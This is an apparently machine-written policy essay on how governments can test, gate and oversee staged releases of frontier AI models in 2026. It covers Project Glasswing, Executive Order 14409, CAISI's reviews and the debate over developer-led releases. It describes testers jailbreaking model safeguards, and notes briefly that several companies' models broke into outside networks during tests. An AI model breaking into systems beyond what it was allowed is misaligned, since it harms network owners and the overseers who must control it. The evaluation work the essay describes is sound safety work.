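# What governments need in order to manage controlled releases of frontier AI models

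## What a controlled release is and what it asks of a government

In a controlled release, a developer launches a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model in stages. Testers and a few chosen users get it first. The public gets access later, with limits, or not at all. The delay gives testers time to find out what the model can do, and gives people who would be hurt by misuse time to prepare. In 2026, US government officials took part by testing models, advising on who should get early access and, for some weeks in June, keeping two models off the market.

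Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this benchmark moves, since a model must match or beat the best of its day to qualify. The think tank says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

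A pre-release review is testing of a model by someone other than its developer before the model is released. Reviewers need to measure separately what the model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as layers. Developers train the model to decline some requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges), and review past use for patterns of abuse.

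A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these layers. Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a minor jailbreak may give the user nothing dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably cannot be ruled out completely.

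A controlled release depends on the developer keeping the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, and can also remove its safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. NIST, the US standards institute, lists an assessment of that model among its work, but no assessment can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer can stage access to such a model only before releasing its files.

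### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest example so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's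 servers, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Those are the developer's reports about its own product, so outside tests matter. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported an improvement over earlier models, especially in attacks that take many steps. UK AISI later tested a newer version on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. It solved the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both networks were small, nobody was defending them, and UK AISI had given the model its initial access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, which covered the April tests, noted that the model could not yet reliably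 attack hardened networks on its own.

Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less certain about the practical gain in finding them.

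Anthropic restricted the model to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. It announced eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These are trusted partners, meaning organisations that get a restricted model early, usually to repair their own defences. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

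The first results came on 22 May in an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

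Outsiders cannot check most of those totals because partners withhold the details until users have installed the fixes. The open-source figures are more informative. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. About one in ten of the reviewed findings was therefore false, and nearly four in ten were either false or less serious than the model had estimated. That is a good record for a bug-finder, but somebody still has to check every finding.

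On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the upgrade that Glasswing partners received with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic expected partners to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So nine weeks after the first announcement, the public had a model roughly as capable as the one the company had held back, but with the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

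Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Hackers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with its strongest models for 30 days to catch attacks spread across many requests. In October it opened a three-tier access programme for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work.

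### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials all along, but no published rule said what those officials were supposed to do. President Trump signed one on 2 June. Executive Order 14409 is an instruction to federal agencies, and it does not bind companies. Five US bodies recur in it and in the disputes that followed:

- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, a role set out under its newest name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
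- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury is the finance ministry, and the order gives it the lead in coordinating software repairs.
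- The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with releases. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The Director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. In the order's loose wording, "determination" strictly refers to the threshold, but the natural reading is that the Director also decides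 which models have passed it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it a developer can do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders;
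3. work with the government to select the trusted partners who will have early access.

It is easy to misread the 30 days. They run up to the moment when the first outside partners get the model, and the public may wait much longer. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so a full window for that model would probably have opened in February, four months before Fable 5 came out. (An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).)

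Under its last clause, the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not have created such a requirement by order anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

The order is limited in scope and funding. It covers only hacking, so a model that excelled at designing biological viruses but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model, even though CAISI's remit and Fable 5's classifiers both extend to biological and chemical weapons. The agencies must also do the work within existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury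 had not specifically requested funds in the 2027 budget for its part of the work.

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. The order is public, but the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

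The main events of 2026 began with Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April. Executive Order 14409 and the expansion of Glasswing followed on 2 June, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Export controls on both models began on 12 June and ended on 30 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 entered limited preview on 26 June and was cleared for a broad launch on 8 July. The voluntary framework was completed by 1 August, and three-tier access at Anthropic began on 6 October.

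### Seven tasks for a government

A government that wants to take part in a release like this one has seven jobs, which require quite different people and powers.

| Task | People | Equipment and information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a model is coming | Liaison staff who can follow a technical briefing | Secure channels to each developer | An agreement with the developer, or a legal duty to notify |
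| Test it | Hackers, AI engineers, biologists, chemists | Computing power, simulated networks, secret test problems | A right of access to the model, with and without safeguards |
| Judge the result against a threshold | Analysts who know what a score means in practice | A benchmark that testers keep renewing | A named official with power to designate |
| Choose early users | Specialists in infrastructure, vetting officers | A map of the software that essential services run on | A say in the developer's choice |
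| Help defenders repair | Engineers who confirm, rank and patch flaws | A clearinghouse for reports, money for maintainers | Power to order repairs on government systems |
| Decide on wider access | Officials who can weigh risk against the cost of delay | Test results for the safeguards | A statute, or the developer's consent |
| Watch what follows | Incident responders, intelligence analysts | Reports of misuse and jailbreaks, tests of new versions | A right to receive reports, power to restrict access |

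In the United States, advance notice depends on the developer coming forward, both under the order and under CAISI's agreements. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies. A liaison officer who hears only about new products will also miss some important changes, because abilities can jump between versions of a model without a launch. For example, the version of Mythos Preview that solved UK AISI's second network was a later iteration of a model the institute had already tested.

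Testing needs the most equipment. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and has had to keep building harder tests as models mastered the old ones. In the United States, a taskforce led by CAISI pools specialists from several departments, and included more than ten agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The classified benchmark also requires secure machines and testers with security clearances. Anthropic has promised to lend government evaluators some of its technical staff, set aside computing power for their tests, and give them early access to both models and safeguards. That would help a good deal, but the company under review would then be supplying some of the staff and computing power used to evaluate its own models.

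A threshold has to separate models even when their test results are too close to rank them reliably. On UK AISI's first network, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much by chance in about one comparison in four. An official who had to designate one of these models and clear the other would want many more attempts or a different test, and either would take time from a window of at most 30 days.

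Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself, and the list leaned towards large technology firms whose code everyone else depends on, which is a sensible place to start. Section 2 of the order also directs CISA to help get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Few of these are likely to have staff who could run such a model, let alone meet the security requirements that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) sets for new participants. Someone in government therefore has to know which small operators matter and what help they need before access is useful to them.

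Project Glasswing had trouble getting flaws repaired. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. Part of the gap arose because much of the customary 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had still to run, and because some maintainers patch without announcing it. But some had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes as fast as the reports arrived. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. To address this, the order provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, check them and decide which patches come first. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. But neither the clearinghouse nor CISA gains any power over the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared code, and those volunteers are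 short of time.

The order covers the period before trusted partners get a model and the choice of those partners, but it provides no procedure for deciding on wider access. Even so, OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for clearance before the broad launch.

Monitoring a model after its release requires some agreement on what counts as an emergency, and none exists yet. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gets a model to list bugs that weaker models can also find would score low on the first of these, even if it looked alarming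 in a report. Anthropic has also committed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, though the order doesn't require any developer to do so.

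## The case for leaving release decisions to developers

Some people think a government should take on very few of these seven tasks. They think the developer should decide when a model is ready, and answer to customers, courts and prosecutors if it decides badly. Several people who hold this view have worked in or advised the Trump White House.

Supporters of leaving release decisions to developers usually argue against regulating AI models like medicines. US companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a similar process for AI models, which would be released to the public only once "proven safe". The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, walked the remark back that evening, according to Bailey (2026) in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game.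 Washington Wasn't Ready*. On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI," as reported in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. He argued that AI progress would slow down if every release had to pass through a central agency and a company's lawyers.

### Where its holders differ

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made this case well before Mythos Preview. In R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), they wrote that proposals for licensing, mandatory audits and expanded developer liability were together a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Thierer's argument is partly historical. He argues that the United States went through the digital revolution without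 a federal internet agency and "does not need a Department of AI now" (quoted in R Street's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI*).

Chilson's newsletter has since published a position that gives government a larger role. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opposes requiring approval before release, but supports voluntary testing, shared standards and rapid response to concrete threats. It also calls early access for cybersecurity defenders reasonable.

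The investor Marc Andreessen worries most about startups. In Chicago Booth's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?*, he recalls officials telling him not to fund startups because AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" that the government would control and protect from competition. This is his own paraphrase of a private conversation, and his firm makes its money from startups.

David Sacks's position is harder to classify. He was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In May he, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the draft of Executive Order 14409, and Trump called off the signing. The draft scheme was voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 June Sacks endorsed a version with the review window cut from 90 days to 30. He called the cut a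 "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying a release (MLex, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). A source told Axios that Sacks had also kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

Sacks, one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation, accepts controlled releases for a few models but objects to making developers seek approval. In the post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he said that the order should cover models that bring a real jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and leave out routine updates. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had already noticed the shift in Sacks's position. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), Ball interpreted an interview Sacks gave that spring as meaning that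 such models need "some sort of staggered release", presumably with a role for the government.

### The argument, premise by premise

**Developers know more than officials.** A drug has fixed chemical properties, so trials can bound its risks. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and a nearly endless range of inputs, and even its makers cannot predict or eliminate its false statements. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) concludes from this that an official certificate of safety would give false comfort.

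He is probably right about certificates. But if developers cannot predict their models' failures, there is also reason to doubt their judgement that a model is ready. A test can be useful without certifying anything, such as by showing how often a model breaks into a particular simulated network. Government testers also sometimes find things that others miss, as UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 suggests.

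**Wide access helps defenders more than attackers.** Ball gives the most careful version of this argument, though he wants more outside checking than the others here. Companies that maintain software have every reason to fix its flaws. Governments have mixed motives, because their spies and military hackers sometimes keep a flaw secret to use it. A government regulator with the power to hold models back would therefore have a reason to hoard them. Foreign agencies may also already be exploiting some of the flaws that Mythos finds, and repairing those flaws would stop them.

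This is a good argument for giving many defenders the model quickly, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody on the same day. By late May, maintainers of open-source projects had patched only a small share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for the rest. A commentary in Lawfare, a law and security site, expresses doubt that staggering releases achieves much. It recommends waiting and measuring how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether vendors patch them, and what older and open-weight models can find.

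**Review powers grow, and large firms capture them.** Established companies can afford compliance costs that startups often cannot. Lyons was therefore unsurprised when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, and he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that firms have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". The show notes to *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, also complain of a "regulatory capture playbook" at certain AI companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that requiring developers to get permission first might be an unlawful prior restraint, because models produce speech.

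Regulatory capture is a serious worry for AI in general but less so at the frontier, because a threshold set at Mythos's level of hacking ability would exempt nearly every startup. There is better evidence for the fear that government powers will grow, even without the theory that regulators become more rigid with age. Before the order, Anthropic apparently asked the White House whether it could give Mythos Preview to more operators of critical infrastructure, and the White House refused. By Ball's account, the White House used no formal process and relied on no particular legal authority.

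**Delay helps China catch up.** Trump gave a version of this reason for calling off the May signing, saying that the United States was ahead and he did not want to get in the way. Sacks had warned in January that pessimism about AI could lose the United States the race, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. Companies objected that their Chinese rivals faced no equivalent testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. That article describes the rejected draft as mandatory, but Fortune and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* both describe it as voluntary, so the companies may have been objecting to what the scheme could become. The strength of this premise depends on how long reviews take and how far behind Chinese developers are.

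**The law already covers harm.** Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital commits a crime whether or not anyone reviewed the model, and the developer may face a lawsuit. Lyons expects practitioners to learn from such cases, one at a time, which abilities and design choices cause real injury, and to build standards from that experience. Sacks relies even more on the courts. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary, and to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

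Sacks wants liability to take the place of a regulator, while the 2023 paper by Thierer and Chilson lists expanded liability among the dangers. Both can be right only if existing liability law is already strong enough, and few court cases have tested it against a frontier model. The European Union is about to tighten its liability law. From 9 December 2026, Constantin notes, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not need to prove negligence. But the EU also has binding rules in its AI Act, so its experience will not show how liability works alone.

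### The accord of 29 September 2026

The policy closest to this view is a one-page accord that Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI. Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

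The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place and to have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. Each would also set up a board committee to evaluate its internal and external auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protections against unintended access to systems, a current concern because several companies' models had broken into outside networks during tests that summer. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

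These steps concern how a company runs itself and let it choose its own release dates. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of them in some form or had committed to them. The audit reports go to the company's own board, so a director would learn of a failed control before any government official did, and officials might never learn of it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. He said the companies would "be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, and that about ten people would sit on a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also promised to name an overseer within days. By 8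 November the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did say that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on risks.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

The main objection is that a developer collects the profits from a release but would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $50 million. A delay that removed the risk but cost the company $200 million would therefore benefit society at shareholders' expense. This gap exists whenever the possible damage exceeds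 what a company can pay, and a larger legal penalty does not close it. Ball, who opposes most regulation, makes an exception for catastrophic risks because markets and lawsuits often handle them badly.

Defenders of this view can point to cases where developers showed restraint that no law required. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which Lyons treats as the example for responsible developers to follow, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Companies also have a reputational reason to be careful, since their reputations can suffer long before a court rules. These cases show that developers sometimes stop, but both companies are at the front of the field, and a company trying to catch up would give up more by waiting.

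The companies' own leaders seem to doubt that any of them can hold back alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss how to coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Musk backed the idea. Sacks thought they were forming a cartel, and said that companies had a basic duty to make their products safe and should not demand favours for it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with Bloomberg. He may be right about the motive, but if the executives meant what they said, reputation and liability were not slowing them enough.

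A better reply is that officials also bear only some of the consequences of their mistakes. The public blames a regulator for a harmful product but rarely for a useful one that arrived late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after Europeans could get it, and calls the deaths from such delays an "invisible graveyard". A drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. This reply is strong for ordinary harms, because courts can make a company pay for them and late releases also hurt people. It is much weaker for harms too large for any company to pay for. It is also aimed at Hassett's suggestion, which is very different from a voluntary 30-day period.

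### What the view still asks of government

Even a government that leaves releases to developers needs people who understand the models. A court hearing a liability case has to decide whether a safeguard was reasonable, and someone has to take the measurements for the wait-and-measure approach and run any voluntary tests. Sacks told Bloomberg that he would accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, but he has questioned the independence of METR, a well-known evaluation group. Someone has to decide which auditors qualify, and the companies that pay them are poorly placed to do it.

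Bailey rejects the FDA model as firmly as Lyons does, but still wants a much stronger CAISI, because a government with no reliable view of new abilities can only react to them. An official who hears that a model is dangerous and can't check the claim can either ignore the warning or block the model. An official with good testers could ask for a particular safeguard, or find that older models could match the alarming result.

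The Trump administration came close to trying both extremes. Ball argues that its senior officials played down catastrophic risks until Mythos, and were then so unprepared that they began stumbling into something like licensing with no legal basis. In June the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Krishnan promised on 3 July that there would be no FDA for AI, five days before GPT-5.6 was cleared.

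## The case for a civilian testing centre that grows with experience

Bailey wants a stronger CAISI so that officials who leave releases to developers at least know what the models can do. Others would go further and have CAISI review frontier models before release, with the developers' consent, and gain money, staff and legal standing as it shows that it can do the work. Voluntary review by CAISI has support from people and organisations that disagree about much else, including a former Trump White House adviser, OpenAI, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

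### CAISI's record up to mid-2026

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

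That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The model solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges set by the US testers, one fewer than the best of three comparison models. On multiple-choice biology questions it mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics software. Both institutes routinely got past the safeguards, and the US testers did so with jailbreaks that were already public.

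Anthropic had these findings before it released the model on 22 October. Weak safeguards probably mattered little for a model that solved only 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks in the British tests, but they would be alarming in a model like Mythos Preview. The testers had limited time and resources, and NIST called the results preliminary. A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development.

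In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He complained of "censorship and regulations" passed off as national security, but kept the voluntary agreements and the testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also tasks CAISI with examining foreign models for hidden backdoors and representing the United States in opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad.

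CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Congressional Research Service noted that the first agreements made no provision for public transparency, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore check only part of its record, which is a difficulty for a plan under which the centre earns new powers by doing good work.

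CAISI also had no basis in statute. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would provide one. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, an amount its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

### What its supporters ask for

The most modest plan, proposed in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), needs no new law. Developers would give CAISI any model with important new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If tests showed that the model threatened essential systems, CAISI would tell CISA at once, and CISA's director would decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could use the existing Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private bodies look for weaknesses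 and protect their networks.

Ball and Frazier think that the mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably qualify. That seems a stretch, because a launch makes many attacks more likely without making any specific one imminent. The hand-off is still useful, since a test result doesn't protect a hospital or water company until somebody acts on it.

In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agree that voluntary reviews by CAISI are the right place to start, but they want CAISI to expand its team and prepare now for open-weight models. Its tests and standards for those models would have to assume that the safeguards will fail. They also want the government to prepare for models that help people design biological weapons. Software companies could take only weeks to patch many of the flaws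 that Mythos found, but pathogen surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to build.

In *Radical Optionality*, the lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue that a government should avoid strict rules for now and quickly build its ability to regulate well later. They want Congress to put CAISI into law, fund it and widen its mandate. They also propose that developers report safety information to the government, that employees who report dangers be protected, and that the government hire more experts than its current work requires. A "reserve corps" from private companies could join these experts in an emergency.

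OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building up CAISI before making its evaluations mandatory. In the first phase, CAISI would get a basis in law, funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once it can handle the work, the law would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan would suit OpenAI, since the company would keep the final decision on whether to release its models.

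Mingyan Liu makes a narrower request in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the threshold in Trump's order, with no outside check. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, rather than give that role to CAISI. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the developers.

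### A review, step by step

Before the order, Dean Ball sketched how a review of a model's hacking ability could work. CAISI, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would design the tests. Combined with his later article with Frazier, the process would run as follows:

1. The developer supplies three versions of the model. One has no safeguards. Another has only the safeguards trained into the model. The last is the full system, including the classifiers.
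2. Testers run the same hacking tests on each version. In 2024 CAISI's methods included questions with known answers, tasks in a simulated environment with software tools, and attempts by specialists to jailbreak the model.
3. The testers combine the three scores into an average, which may give some versions more weight than others.
4. They compare the average with a threshold. The threshold can never be lower than the score of the best open-weight model available anywhere, and it rises whenever a better one appears.
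5. A model below the threshold goes on sale as usual. A model above it gets a staged release, and CISA starts helping defenders.

Developers already do the first step. NIST says they frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both governments' testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

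Ball doesn't specify how much the score for each version of a model should count, and the verdict can depend on this. In an invented example, a closed model, which stays on its developer's machines, completes 90% of the tests without safeguards, 45% with the model's own safeguards and 15% as a full system. A new open-weight model completes 62%, and testers give it a score of 62 for all three versions because anyone can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight model already available scores 55, so the threshold is 55.

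| Weights (no safeguards / model safeguards / full system) | Closed model | New open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 50, normal release | 62, staged release |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 60, staged release | 62, staged release |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 36, normal release | 62, staged release |

Under equal weighting, the public gets the closed model immediately, although its underlying hacking ability is much greater. The developer of the open-weight model would have to delay publishing its files. This is the problem Leicht and Phillips-Robins foresee, in which the bar for open-weight models becomes prohibitively high.

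One way to choose the weights is to treat them as probabilities. Equal weights would then mean an attacker has a one in three chance of reaching the unprotected model, through theft or a universal jailbreak. That looks too high for Fable 5, given how well its classifiers held up in the bug bounty, but UK AISI's progress against them suggests the chance isn't zero. Even if the probabilities are accurate, an average can hide a small chance of a very bad outcome. A safer design would keep the scores separate and set a limit for each.

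The moving threshold causes a different problem. If a Chinese company published the new open-weight model without asking anyone, the threshold would rise to 62 and the closed model would clear it under all three sets of weights. This is partly reasonable, because holding a model back achieves little when attackers already have one as good. But without its safeguards, the closed model still scores 90, far above anything attackers have. The least cautious developer in the world would also set the threshold for everyone else.

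### Why build before the need is clear

Winter and Bullock's case rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to handle them. The third is that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with such large military uses. The fourth is that the institutions needed for this oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence will start too late. Building early still allows a government to do nothing, and it avoids having to respond with only the powers and people already in place.

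The last assumption matters most for controlled releases, and it does not depend on expecting anything like an industrial revolution. CAISI's history supports it only partly. The institute signed its first agreements within a year of Biden's order and published test results soon afterwards, so a small testing team can start fairly quickly. But CAISI still had no statutory basis in mid-2026, the sort of delay Winter and Bullock have in mind.

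They take the argument to an extreme by saying that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. In their view, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over, as long as it does not slow innovation. This reasoning would justify almost any programme with a plausible rationale. It also does not help officials decide what to do first, which matters because good testers are much scarcer than money.

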